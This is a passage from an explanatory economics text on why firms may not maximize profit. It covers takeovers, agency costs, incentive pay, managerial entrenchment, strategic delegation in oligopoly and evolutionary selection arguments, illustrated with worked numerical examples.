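The companies acquired in 1955–60 had lower profits and lower valuation ratios than the survivors, but Singh found that they also grew more slowly. They look more like sluggish companies than overambitious ones, which is evidence against excessive growth being the usual cause of a low valuation. The threat of takeover may still have restrained growth, because managers who wanted growth and knew how far they could safely pursue it would have stopped short of that limit.

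The differences in profitability between acquired and surviving companies were also small. In *Take-Overs, Economic Natural Selection, and the Theory of the Firm*, Singh (1975) tried to sort the companies of 1967–70 into the two groups by their profitability. His method had a 46% chance of misclassifying a company, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Later studies used better statistical methods but mostly did no better at telling targets from survivors by their rates of return. Raiders can hardly have imposed a strict standard of profit if the companies they bought earned about the same as the ones they left alone.

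Kuehn (1975), in *Linear Probability Models of Takeovers I*, expected takeovers to become more likely as the valuation ratio fell, and tested this separately in 67 industries. He found no pattern to which industries fitted the theory, and comparing each company with its industry's average did not generally improve the results. He therefore pooled all 3,566 companies for *The Probit Model of Takeovers* (1975).

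Kuehn concluded that the valuation constraint existed in the form Marris had described. But in *Takeover Raiders and The Growth Maximisation Hypothesis* (1975) he admitted that the acquired companies gave no grounds for preferring Marris's theory to profit maximization, or to theories in which managers have other goals. Under any of these theories, buyers could prefer companies whose shares are cheap, and shares can be cheap because the managers are incompetent.

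Skill can also hide a manager's aim. Suppose a better-run company has a profit rate of 0.18 − 10g² and its managers push growth to 8%. Its valuation ratio is 1.8, higher than the 1.59 that the ordinary company reaches when its managers serve only the shareholders. Slower growth, at about 5.5%, would raise the better company's ratio to 2.1, but an outsider who doesn't know its profit curve couldn't know that.

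In Marris's account, raiders correct the mistakes of managers who grow their firms too fast, so profits should rise after a takeover. Singh compared the profitability of merged companies with the combined profitability of buyer and target before the deal, allowing for changes in their industries. It was worse in 66% of cases after one year and in 77% after three. Buyers also kept the executives of unsuccessful companies about as often as those of successful ones, so managers suffered less from failure than the theory supposes.

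A study of 65 hostile and 139 friendly British takeovers between 1985 and 1996 found that profitability rose significantly after the hostile ones and changed little after the friendly ones, but the hostile buyers' shareholders did not gain in the long run. Cosh and Hughes think that takeovers as a whole are consistent either with managers pursuing their own interests or with the economist Richard Roll's explanation that bidders are too confident they have valued the target correctly. An overconfident buyer who wanted only profit could produce the same poor results as one who wanted a bigger company.

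## Why do owners not get managers who pursue profit?

If takeovers restrain managers only loosely, owners need another way to get the profit they want. They could hire managers who care about profit, or write contracts that reward managers for it. Principal-agent theory, which economists developed in the 1970s, explains why such contracts only partly work. In this theory a principal, such as an owner, hands decisions to an agent, such as a manager, and cannot observe everything the agent does or knows. Oliver Williamson had already described how managers might use the freedom this gives them.

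### Managers who like staff

Williamson's *The Economics of Discretionary Behavior* (1964) started from Berle and Means's question of whether the people who control a corporation will run it for its stockholders. As Williamson recalled in *Microanalytic Business History*, he assumed that managers were often in effective control and maximized their own utility, the satisfaction of their preferences. They valued profit, but also a large staff and company-paid perquisites such as grand offices and private jets. Koutsoyiannis (1975), in *O. Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion*, describes profit as a constraint on these managers, who endanger their jobs if they don't pay shareholders a minimum dividend.

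Williamson (1972) called the taste for such spending "expense preference." Suppose a manager values the company's profit dollar for dollar and gets an extra 20 cents' worth of satisfaction from each dollar spent on staff. He will hire until the last dollar of staff brings in only 80 cents of revenue, whereas a profit maximizer would stop at a full dollar. With a 25% tax on profits, each dollar spent on staff reduces after-tax profit by only 75 cents, so the manager hires until the last dollar brings in about 73 cents. The tax has the opposite effect on Baumol's sales maximizer, who must cut output to restore the minimum profit. Williamson's manager would also have to cut back if the tax pushed profit below the minimum.

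Caves and Krepps (1993), in *Fat*, looked for excess staff in American manufacturing, where the share of employees outside production rose from 28.3% in 1973 to 35.4% in 1987. They found that by the 1980s surges of imports and changes in corporate control significantly reduced the number of these employees, and that shareholders had come to welcome announcements of white-collar layoffs. This would be expected if managers had hired more people than profit required and could no longer keep them. But Caves and Krepps could not rule out that a profit maximizer might also cut office staff when imports rise.

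### Ten cents on the dollar

Williamson took managers' taste for comforts as given. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, asked how far managers would indulge it under different ownership arrangements. They began with a founder who runs a company she owns outright. She buys a grand office only if it is worth its full price to her. If she sells 90% of the shares and stays on as manager, a dollar spent on the office costs her 10 cents and the other shareholders 90 cents. She will now buy comforts worth as little as 10 cents on the dollar to her.

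As an invented example, suppose the first dollar spent on comforts is worth $1.50 to the founder, and each additional million dollars lowers the value of the next dollar by 25 cents. As sole owner, she stops spending at $2 million. With 10% of the shares, she continues to $5.6 million. The table, in millions of dollars, also shows two audits that would limit her spending.

| Arrangement | Comforts | Audit | Value of company | Worth of comforts to founder | Founder's total |
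|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder owns everything | 2.0 | 0 | 100.0 | 2.5 | 102.5 |
| Sells 90%, no audit | 5.6 | 0 | 96.4 | 4.5 | 100.9 |
| Sells 90%, ordinary audit | 3.0 | 0.5 | 98.5 | 3.4 | 101.9 |
| Sells 90%, strict audit | 2.2 | 1.5 | 98.3 | 2.7 | 101.0 |

Buyers who expect the founder to spend extra on her own comforts pay correspondingly less for their shares, so she ends up with the value of the company plus what the comforts are worth to her. Because she bears the whole cost of her future spending, it is in her interest to accept an audit before she sells.

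Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to control the agent, through audits, budgets, rules and incentive pay. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, for example by paying for the audit herself or by signing a contract that limits her decisions. Residual loss is what the principal loses because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would be best for the principal. Under the ordinary audit, monitoring costs are $0.5 million and residual loss is $1 million.

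The strict audit would remove most of the residual loss, but it would cost an extra $1 million and save only $0.8 million. So under the best of these contracts, the founder still spends $1 million more on comforts than a sole owner would. Jensen and Meckling argued that this spending is not made inefficient by the fact that free monitoring would prevent it, just as an economy is not made inefficient by a scarcity of iron ore. The founder will sell only if the cash is worth more to her than the $0.6 million she loses overall, perhaps because it pays for a project she could not afford alone.

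This argument is more convincing for a founder than for the managers of an old company with scattered shareholders. Those managers never sold the company, so they lose less than she does from a low share price and have less reason to volunteer for an audit.

Jensen and Meckling argued that as a manager's stake in the firm falls, she has less reason to search for profitable ventures or learn about new technology. They thought this was a more important problem than comforts such as her office, since it could cost owners more.

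Jensen and Meckling denied that competition eliminates agency costs. A company whose rivals all have agency costs at least as high will not lose its market to them. Agency costs would disappear from an industry only if enough people could both run such a company and afford to own all of it. Williamson had been more willing to rely on competition, writing in 1964 that firms that persistently depart from profit maximization will disappear where competitors are numerous and entry is easy.

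Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, object that a small stake in a company can be a large part of one person's wealth. They imagine a chief executive whose entire fortune is 5% of a company worth $1 billion. If she spends $100 million of the company's money on a worthless project, she loses $5 million, a tenth of what she owns. She would have to enjoy the project a great deal to go ahead. The objection is good when managers' savings are tied up in the company, but a manager who owned 0.1% would lose only $100,000 on the same project.

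Ma and Shleifer also point out that the stake needed to restrain a manager depends on how much she gains from each dollar the company loses. A manager might get only a few cents' worth of prestige from a dollar of needless investment, so a modest stake is enough to deter her. If she can sell the company's property to herself for less than it is worth, she gains a full dollar for each dollar the company loses, and a 5% stake hardly matters. They argue that owners need the law to stop such sales.

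### Paying for what owners can measure

Incentive pay requires a measure that rises when the owners do well. Steven Kerr, in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), collected cases in which organizations rewarded something else. In one, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and judged accuracy by counting complaints and returned cheques. Patients complain about underpayment but rarely about overpayment. The company also wanted staff to settle claims within two days, which discouraged them from asking doctors for details. New employees soon learned to pay the larger amount when in doubt.

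It may be impossible to reward much office work for what it adds to profit. According to Caves and Krepps, personnel specialists agreed that managers can at best measure white-collar output in units they cannot convert into revenue, such as the number of memoranda produced. They also warned that bonuses based on such measures easily distort how people spend their time.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this distortion in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an agent has several tasks that compete for his time, and the principal can measure some better than others. Suppose a plant manager will work 50 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how he divides them. He can run production or train supervisors, and the owners can measure only production. Each task is worth $1,000 a week times the square root of the hours he spends on it. If he spends 25 hours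 on each, the owners get $10,000 a week.

Now the owners add a bonus for production. It persuades him to work 64 hours, but he spends them all on production because training earns him nothing. The owners pay him more and get less, only $8,000. A smaller bonus would not help, because he was indifferent between the two tasks, so any bonus for production makes him drop training.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when the owner can measure one of an employee's tasks perfectly. Owners can also divide the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest for a salary. But they can't do this with a chief executive, whose job is to weigh all these tasks against each other.

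A company's share price is also an imperfect proxy for its long-run value, although it seems to avoid the difficulty by reflecting whatever investors can learn about every task. Jensen believed in it for many years but, according to Ma and Shleifer, reconsidered after the internet bubble of the late 1990s. When a company's shares are overpriced, a manager who holds many of them will want to keep the price up. Managers in this position made bad acquisitions and manipulated their companies' accounts to sustain investors' hopes of rapid growth. Pay tied to the share price therefore rewarded them for destroying long-run value.

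### The oil companies after the boom

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986), Jensen turned from managers' spending on their own comforts to their pursuit of growth. Free cash flow is the cash left after a company has funded every project expected to earn more than the cost of capital, which is the return investors could get elsewhere. A manager maximizing profit would pay this cash out to shareholders, but one who wants a larger company will spend it on projects that aren't expected to earn more than that.

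Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Companies expected further rises, so exploration looked profitable and the industry expanded. Then consumption fell, expected prices fell with it, and interest rates and drilling costs went up. The industry now needed to shrink, even though its profits were high. A company might still make $20 a barrel on oil it had found cheaply years earlier while losing money on each new barrel it found.

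The oil companies kept exploring. Jensen cited estimates that in the early 1980s their new reserves were worth about 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent on finding and developing them. The companies also bought businesses outside oil. Mobil acquired the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores, and Exxon bought a maker of electrical equipment.

During the boom, managers would have drilled whether they wanted profit, wanted a bigger company, or were simply replacing each year's production with new reserves as oil companies always had, so their spending did not show which motive they had. Once drilling became unprofitable, a manager who wanted profit should have stopped. Continued drilling is evidence against a well-informed pursuit of profit, though managers who expected another price rise could have drilled in good faith. The purchase of department stores is harder to explain by habit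 or optimism about oil, and it suggests that some managers wanted to keep cash inside the company, either to make it bigger or to make their jobs safer.

### Reputation, large shareholders and debt

Eugene Fama replied to the pessimists in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (1980), arguing that the market for managers can discipline them even when they own no shares. The manager's board and other companies watch how the company performs and revise their estimate of what the manager is worth. If wasting a million dollars lowers the present value of a manager's future pay by a million dollars, the manager bears the full cost, as a sole owner would.

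The adjustment may be much smaller than that. A chief executive two years from retirement has little future pay to lose, and outsiders may blame poor results on the economy. Boards might also pay more to people who have run bigger, rather than more profitable, companies, which would give a manager who cares about reputation another reason to pursue growth.

Shareholders can monitor managers, but they face the free-rider problem that Grossman and Hart found in takeovers. In the founder's company, the ordinary audit cost $0.5 million and reduced spending on comforts by $2.6 million. A shareholder who paid for it alone would gain only if she owned more than about 19% of the shares. Large shareholders therefore have more reason to monitor, although they may use their power to enrich themselves at the expense of small ones.

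Giving directors more shares has mixed results. Morck et al. compared 371 large American companies in 1980 using Tobin's Q, which divides a company's market value, including its debt, by the cost of replacing its physical assets, and is closely related to Marris's valuation ratio. As the directors' combined holding rose from almost nothing to 5%, Q rose by about 0.3, a large increase given the average of 0.85. Between 5% and 25% it fell by about as much, and beyond that it rose slowly. Morck et al. suggest that shares give directors a reason to care about value at every level of ownership, but that somewhere above 5% they also bring enough votes to protect the directors from everybody else. The exact turning points are uncertain because Morck et al. chose them mostly for how well they fitted the data. Other differences between companies may also affect both their value and who owns them.

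Williamson came to put more trust in the way companies organize themselves. A company with separate departments for manufacturing, sales and engineering cannot work out how much profit each one makes, so department heads can pursue their own ends. Du Pont and General Motors reorganized into product divisions, each with its own profit figure, under a head office that compared them and moved cash to the best. Williamson saw this structure as a miniature capital market, and he played down his earlier theory as he became persuaded that the structure worked. However, it does nothing to stop the head office from spending too much, as happened in the oil industry.

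Jensen's remedy was debt. Managers who promise higher dividends can change their minds, but if they miss an interest payment, the lenders can take the company to court and may end up owning it. Heavy borrowing therefore forces managers to pay out free cash flow. Debt also creates a conflict between shareholders and lenders, which Jensen and Meckling had already analysed. Suppose a company owes $80 million and can choose between a project that will certainly leave it with $100 million and another that has equal chances of leaving it with $200 million or nothing, which is also $100 million on average. The safe project gives shareholders $20 million, while the risky one gives them $60 million on average and cuts the lenders' average from $80 million to $40 million. Lenders who expect this will charge more or insist on restrictions, and those are agency costs too.

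### Managers who make themselves hard to replace

Each of these checks depends on somebody being able to remove the manager, or at least threaten to. Investments that depend on the manager's own skills weaken that threat. In *Management entrenchment*, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny give the example of a railroad with a large free cash flow. Its chief executive is the best person available to run it, and can pay out the cash or spend it on the railroad.

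Suppose that x million dollars of new track will bring in 20√x million under a railroad's current manager, and four-fifths as much under the best replacement. The owners do best if he spends $100 million, which brings in $200 million. Replacing him would then cost them $40 million in revenue. If the board pays him a tenth of the cost of replacing him and he owns 10% of the shares, he does best by spending about $139 million. The track then brings in $236 million, so the owners' gain before his pay falls from $100 million to about $97 million. But the cost of replacing him rises to $47 million, which raises his pay by about $0.7 million, while he loses only $0.4 million on his shares. With 1% of the shares he would choose to spend $888 million, far more than the $596 million the track would bring in. A board would surely stop him earlier, and Shleifer and Vishny note that such a limit could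 be added to their model.

The track protects the manager because nobody can get the money back by selling it. Hiring staff would not protect him, since a new chief executive could dismiss them. A manager who wants security will therefore spend the shareholders' money differently from one who wants a large staff, and it may be possible to tell them apart. Shleifer and Vishny's model also gives a new explanation of the growth that Baumol and Marris observed. A manager may not care about size at all, and may expand the one business he is good at because doing so protects his job.

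### Where the aim comes from

Baumol, Marris and Williamson assumed what managers want and worked out what their firms would do. Agency theorists start from more basic wants, such as money, comfort and an easy life, and derive managers' behaviour from how owners pay them and what owners can observe. Jensen and Meckling warned against asking what a firm's objective is, because a firm is a legal fiction through which many people make contracts and, like the wheat market, has no motives.

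The two approaches can predict the same behaviour until the manager's pay changes. In the example used for Baumol's model, profit is highest at 30 units and revenue at 50. A manager who wants only money and receives 1% of revenue will sell 50 units if the owners' minimum profit allows it, so he will look like a sales maximizer. If the owners switch his bonus to 1% of profit, he will drop to 30. A manager who likes running a big company for its own sake would still sell more than 30 units after the switch, though fewer than before if he also likes money.

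Agency theory is the better guide to what owners can do, because it identifies the contract as something they can change. But it still needs assumptions about people's aims. The founder spent $5.6 million because of how much she was assumed to enjoy comforts, and Jensen and Meckling acknowledged that agency costs depend on managers' tastes. An economist who can choose those tastes freely can explain nearly any extravagance, much as one who can choose Baumol's minimum profit can explain nearly any output. Most of the theory also assumes that owners want a manager who pursues profit, but when a firm has only a few rivals, its owners may do better with one who doesn't.

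## Can a firm earn more by not aiming at profit?

A firm with only a few rivals can earn more under a manager who wants sales than under one who wants profit, if its rivals sell less when they expect it to sell more. In models of strategic delegation, owners who want only profit give their managers a different aim because of how rivals will respond. *Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on commitment and credits John Vickers (1985) with helping to bring it into the study of industries.

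### A sales bonus that rivals can see

In the market used to illustrate Baumol's model, the price is $100 minus $1 for each unit sold, and each unit costs $40 to make. Suppose two firms share this market, have no fixed costs, and decide at the same time how much to produce. The profit on each unit is then $60 minus $1 for each unit the two firms produce in total. If both managers maximize profit, each firm produces 20 units, the price is $60, and each firm earns $400.

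Now suppose the first owner offers her manager a bonus that makes each unit sold worth as much to him as an extra $15 of profit. He then behaves as if a unit cost only $25 to make. The second manager knows about the bonus, expects the first firm to produce more, and cuts back. The first firm produces 30 units and the second 15. The price is $55, so the first firm earns $450 and the second $225.

The whole gain comes from the second firm cutting its output. If it had kept producing 20 units, the first would have earned only $300 by producing 30. A manager who wanted profit could not get the same result by announcing that he would make 30 units. The rival would not believe him, because once it had cut back to 15, he could earn $506 by making 22.5 instead. The bonus makes the announcement believable because it makes the manager want to produce 30.

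The second owner can offer a bonus too. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyzes what happens when each owner chooses the best contract given the other's. In the example, both choose a bonus of $12 a unit, which has the same effect as telling the managers to maximize a mixture of 70% profit and 30% revenue. Each firm makes 24 units, the price falls to $52, and each earns $288. Each would earn $400 if neither offered a bonus, but an owner who dropped the bonus while the rival kept it would earn only $256, and the rival would earn $448. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

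Customers gain from the lower price. The bonuses also shift production towards the firm with lower costs, if there is one. If the second firm's unit cost were $46, the first would have 58% of the market when both managers aimed at profit and 63% when both owners offered their best bonuses.

### When a sales bonus backfires

Fershtman and Judd also considered firms that sell slightly different products and compete on price. When one cuts its price, the other cuts too, and both earn less. Each owner therefore wants a manager who is reluctant to cut prices, so she penalizes him for sales. Suppose each firm sells 60 units, minus two for every dollar of its own mark-up over cost, plus one for every dollar of its rival's mark-up. If both managers maximize profit, they charge $20 over cost and each firm earns $800. If each owner instead sets the penalty on sales that maximizes her own firm's profit,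 the mark-up rises to about $21.80 and each firm earns $833.

Sklivas found the same contrast in the same year. When owners choose their managers' incentives strategically, firms that compete on quantity behave more like perfect competitors, and firms that compete on price behave more like a cartel. So owners who want to delegate need to know whether firms in their industry compete on quantity or on price.

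They also depend on there being few rivals. With ten firms in the first example, the best bonus falls from $12 a unit to about $5, and it shrinks towards zero as more firms enter. A monopolist would pay its manager for profit alone, because it has no rivals to influence.

Each owner could instead order the manager to make 20 units. A manager under such an order would not cut back when the rival became aggressive, so the rival would have no reason to offer a sales bonus. Fershtman and Judd accept that if owners knew demand exactly, they would probably settle on orders like these, since both would earn more. But they argue that owners hire managers partly to find out about demand after the contract is signed, and a fixed order would prevent the managers from using what they learn.

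The objection that has worried economists most concerns secrecy. According to Ritz, Michael Katz argued in 1991 that a contract has no strategic value if rivals cannot see it or if the owner can renegotiate it. In the example, the first owner would like the rival to believe in the bonus while she secretly paid her manager for profit, and a rival who suspected this would not cut back. Later theorists and experimenters found that a commitment can have some value even when rivals see it imperfectly or not at all. Ritz concludes that secrecy may be less of a problem than Katz thought, but that the models still depend on owners not renegotiating.

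### Do owners do this?

Ritz found that General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch all told their shareholders in 2004 that executives' pay depended partly on market share. He showed that when firms compete on quantity, their owners do better with market-share bonuses than with sales bonuses. A manager paid for market share reacts less to the rival's output, so the rival's owner has less to gain from aggression. If both owners in the example used market-share bonuses, each firm would earn about $315 instead of $288.

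Those documents don't show why the boards chose market share. The boards may have thought it would lead to profit later, or the managers may have wanted it. General Motors' committee wrote that management had recommended the "very aggressive" targets.

Better evidence comes from a change in American rules that required public companies, from 2006, to describe their executives' pay in detail, so rivals could see what a chief executive's bonus depended on. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, sorted industries by whether firms tend to retreat or fight back when a rival becomes more aggressive. Where they tend to retreat, a visible sales bonus should raise a firm's profit by making its rivals do so. In those industries, roughly 15% of firms had used revenue-based pay before the rule, and about 10% adopted it for the first time in their first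 year under it. The adoption rate was more than 15% among firms with above-median market shares and less than 7% among the others. Bloomfield found no similar change in the industries where firms fight back.

Rivals also seem to have responded. After the rule took effect, a firm's production costs were about 2.6% lower when its rivals relied one standard deviation more on revenue-based pay, and Bloomfield found no such relationship before the rule. In the published version, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (2021), the change in pay coincides with higher spending on production and lower profit margins, as the prisoners' dilemma would predict. The main weakness is that industries are notoriously difficult to sort, though Bloomfield used three methods. Companies might also have started copying one another's contracts for other reasons once they could read them, but this would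 not explain why the change was concentrated among large firms in one type of industry.

### Useful distortions without a plan

Owners do not have to plan any of this. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, studied a large population whose members meet in pairs and act on their own aims or beliefs, which may be distorted. Those who earn higher actual payoffs become more numerous, perhaps because others imitate them.

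A distortion affects a player's payoff directly, by changing what the player does, and indirectly, by changing how others respond. When the distortion is small, the direct loss is negligible. Suppose the first manager in the quantity example values each unit at an extra $1. If the rival kept producing 20 units, the first firm would lose 25 cents. But the rival cuts back by a third of a unit, and the first firm's profit rises from $400 to about $406. The direct loss grows faster than the indirect gain as the distortion increases, so the firm would earn less than $400 if its manager valued each unit at more than an extra $30.

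In one application, Heifetz and colleagues let players misjudge how much their own actions will earn. The population converges on moderate optimists, and realists die out. When the two firms sell identical products, the formula for the surviving degree of optimism gives exactly $12 in the example. A manager who wants only profit but overestimates the price by $12 will make the same decisions as a realist with a $12 sales bonus.

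The companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), proves that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion, some degree of the distortion benefits the player and selection on actual payoffs will not eliminate it. This does not imply that every aim can survive, because the useful degree may be small or in the opposite direction. Firms that compete on price, for example, benefit from a slight aversion to sales.

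The result also depends on players responding to one another's aims, which they must know or learn from experience. The paper that proves the theorem shows that distortions can survive even when players observe them imperfectly, but a distortion that nobody can detect only lowers the payoff of the player who has it.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes another threat to such results. Suppose the population consists of managers with the $12 bonus, who earn $288 when they meet. A newcomer could make 24 units against them and also earn $288, but make only 15 against another newcomer, so that both earn $450. Among firms, this arrangement between newcomers would be a cartel. Newcomers would do at least as well as everybody else and would spread. But they have to recognize one another and learn a more complicated rule, and the effort this takes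 may be enough to stop them.

### Getting ahead by earning less

Selection may depend on how a firm does compared with its rivals, for instance if lenders finance whichever of two firms did better. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used this possibility against Friedman's argument that firms that survive competition act like profit maximizers. A firm with market power can reduce its own profit while reducing its rivals' profits by more. Schaffer called this behaviour spiteful, though the manager need not feel any ill will.

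Suppose both firms in the quantity example are making 20 units, and the first expands to 30 while the second does nothing. The price falls to $50, the first firm earns $300 and the second earns $200. The first has given up $100 and cost its rival $200. If each firm's lenders require a profit of $250, the first survives and the second fails. The second manager could cut back to 15 units, but the firm would then earn only $225. If the lenders required $350 and the second firm kept making 20 units, both firms would fail.

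Both firms earn the same mark-up on each unit, so the larger producer earns more as long as the price exceeds the unit cost. If each firm keeps trying to get ahead, they stop when both make 30 units, the price has fallen to the unit cost of $40, and neither earns anything. Neither can then get ahead by changing its output, because a firm that made 31 units would lose $31 while its rival lost $30, and a firm that made 29 would earn $29 while its rival earned $30. In 1997 the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved a general result of this kind. If firms copy whichever output earned the most in the last period, and occasionally experiment, the price equals marginal cost in the long run, even if there are only a few firms.

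With many firms, spite makes little difference because profit maximizers already produce nearly the competitive output. If 59 firms shared the market in the example, each would make one unit to maximize profit and about 1.02 units if the price equaled cost.

A firm's survival also depends on which other firms it is compared with. The expanding firm earns $300, which is more than its neighbour but less than firms in other towns where two profit maximizers earn $400 each. If investors compare firms across many separate markets, as Heifetz and colleagues in effect assume, a firm does not improve its chances of survival by lowering its own profit to hurt a rival. Conversely, a firm can earn less than its rival but more than the average firm in other markets. In the example of price competition, an owner who is alone in penalizing sales raises her own profit from $800 to about $804 and her rival's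 to about $829.

Some chief executives are paid directly for relative success, measured by how their company's shares perform against those of its peers. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans found, in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer-Harming Disclosures*, that these companies routinely publish information that lowers their peers' share prices, sometimes naming the peers. The prices do not recover, which suggests that the information is accurate. Publishing it may cost the company very little, so this is not clearly spite in Schaffer's sense, but a manager paid only for the company's own performance would have less reason to do it.

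### Goals that owners cannot measure

Owners without rivals can also benefit from a manager who does not share their aims. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, consider owners who care about two goals, such as current profit and research, but can measure one much better than the other. Both goals add to the company's long-run value. The manager divides a budget between them and knows more than the owners about what each would currently yield.

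A bonus for profit makes the manager act on what he knows about profitable opportunities, as the owners want, but it also shifts the whole budget further towards profit than they would like. Holmström and Milgrom suggested weakening the bonus or dividing the work. Chaigneau and colleagues instead propose hiring a manager who likes research more than the owners do. His taste for research offsets the shift, so the owners can keep a strong bonus for profit.

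Suppose the owners want the budget split equally on average, their measure of profit is perfect, and their measure of research is worthless. If the other quantities in the model equal one, the formulas give these results.

| | Manager who shares the owners' view | Best manager for the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Share he would give research without bonuses | 50% | 75% |
| Bonus per dollar of measured profit | 33 cents | 38 cents |
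| Bonus per dollar of measured research | 17 cents | 13 cents |
| Average share research receives | 33% | 50% |

With either manager, the owners pay something for the worthless measure of research only to counteract the bonus for profit. They need to pay less for it with the manager who favours research, and they gain an eighth more from that manager's knowledge.

The argument requires that owners cannot write a contract on long-run value, that the manager has useful private knowledge, and that the board can tell what candidates care about. An unbiased manager is best when both goals are equally hard to measure, even if both measures are poor. A manager can also be too biased. One who would give nearly everything to research would need such strong profit incentives as a restraint that the owners would do better with someone else.

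Chaigneau and colleagues use the model to defend companies that proclaim a social mission but pay their executives almost entirely for financial results. Such a company may be pursuing its mission by choosing an executive who believes in it and using financial incentives to keep that executive from going too far. But a company that cared only about profit and proclaimed a mission for publicity would pay its executives the same way. One would have to look at whom the board appoints to tell the two apart.

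### Workers who do not work for the money

A profit-maximizing firm can likewise gain from employees who care about something other than pay. Besley and Ghatak (2017), in *The Evolution of Motivation*, ask whether such motivation persists. In their model, workers are either motivated or selfish, and recruits learn their attitudes from existing workers. Recruits are more likely to become motivated if motivated workers are better off than selfish ones. Selection inside the firm therefore depends on workers' well-being, while the firm sets pay to maximize profit.

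The first kind of motivation is not minding effort. Suppose each worker who makes an effort produces $100 of output, and the effort costs a selfish worker anywhere from nothing to $100, with every amount equally likely. Motivated workers bear no cost, but they stop making an effort if the firm offers a bonus. A firm with only selfish workers does best by paying a bonus of $50. Half of them then work, and the firm earns an average of $25 per worker. A firm with only motivated workers pays no bonus and earns $100 per worker. Once more than a fifth of the workers are motivated, the firm does better to abolish the bonus.

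Yet the motivated workers gradually disappear. Without a bonus they work for nothing and are no better off than colleagues who do no work, so recruits have little reason to imitate them. A few of the motivated workers turn selfish each year, and eventually the firm has to bring back the bonus and accept a quarter of the profit. Besley and Ghatak note that this would change if the motivated workers positively enjoyed the work, because they would then be better off than their selfish colleagues.

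Motivation that comes from sharing the firm's mission can last. A cosmetics company might give up animal testing, which costs it money but makes the job more satisfying for workers who care about animals. Those workers are then better off than the others, and recruits tend to become like them. The company will pay for the mission only if enough of its workers already care, so this kind of motivation survives only when their share is above a threshold. A sense of fairness can also survive when workers who hold it punish colleagues who shirk, since this makes selfishness less advantageous.

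A company that starts with only selfish workers and cares only about profit will never adopt the mission, even if it would earn more with a motivated workforce. Besley and Ghatak suggest that a founder who believes in the mission could get the company to the point where the mission is profitable, because such a founder would pay for it before then.

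## Does competition leave only firms that act as if they maximized profit?

A company can survive without adopting its most profitable policy if its rivals have never tried that policy either. This is a problem for the argument that competition removes firms with aims other than profit. Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman made that argument between 1950 and 1953. Later writers often treat their versions as one, but Alchian claimed much less than Friedman.

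### From Alchian to Friedman

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) uses an example to show how much selection could do without foresight. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which one can predict who will keep going, even though none of the travellers knew. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, a different group will get through, although nobody has changed course.

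Alchian thought competitive selection could settle the dispute between Lester and Machlup over whether businessmen respond to higher wages. Suppose half the firms in an industry make a batch of goods with ten workers and $100 worth of machinery, and half use six workers and $180 worth. At a wage of $20, a batch costs either group $300, and it sells for $340. When the wage rises to $25, a batch costs the first group $350 and the second $330. The first group closes, and the average number of workers per batch falls from eight to six, even if every manager truthfully tells an interviewer that he did not adjust his workforce.

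Alchian compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf." Suppose a firm could also make a batch with four workers and $222 of machinery. At the new wage, this method would earn $18, compared with $10 for firms with six workers. But at the old wage it cost $2 more than the other methods, so perhaps nobody uses it, and the firms with six workers survive.

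In 1951 Enke made a stronger claim, which Blume and Easley quote in their survey. He argued that where firms actively compete, and are not "isolated monopolies", the long-run survivors will be those that came close to their best position through luck or skill. Economists can then predict what the industry will do as if every firm knew how to maximize profit.

Friedman's 1953 essay contains the most famous version of this argument. He accepted that a firm's behaviour might come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". But he argued that a firm will prosper and expand if its behaviour happens to match what an informed maximizer would do. Otherwise, he argued, it will tend to lose resources, and only outside money can keep it going. Friedman thought firms behave like maximizers in a wide range of circumstances, and he did not repeat Enke's exception for isolated monopolies.

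A firm that makes losses does lose resources. But a firm that earns less than it could, like the drug maker that produces seven units, can continue without outside help and passes Alchian's test. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, nevertheless credits him with the view that only profit maximizers survive in the long run.

Friedman considered another reason for his assumption more important than selection. Economists had applied the assumption to many particular problems, and the evidence had repeatedly failed to contradict its predictions. He admitted that this record was hard to document.

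### What Friedman's conclusion requires

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what conditions would make selection produce the behaviour of profit maximizers. At least five seem necessary. Some firms must already follow the most profitable policy, and they must keep to it long enough for their profits to matter. Firms that earn more must grow more, and the most profitable policy must stay the same while they grow. If firms can raise money from investors, that money must go to the most profitable ones.

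### Has any firm found the best policy?

Competition can select only among the policies that firms actually follow. Alchian thought chance might supply enough variety, since somebody will pick all eight winners at a racetrack if enough people bet at random. But eight races with ten horses each allow 100 million combinations of picks, and most industries have few firms.

Alchian thought managers copy successful firms rather than choose at random, and that an imperfect copy sometimes turns out better than the original. He thought they also experiment, but that a manager who improves one step at a time can miss the best choice. He compared such a manager to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without finding the top of the mound.

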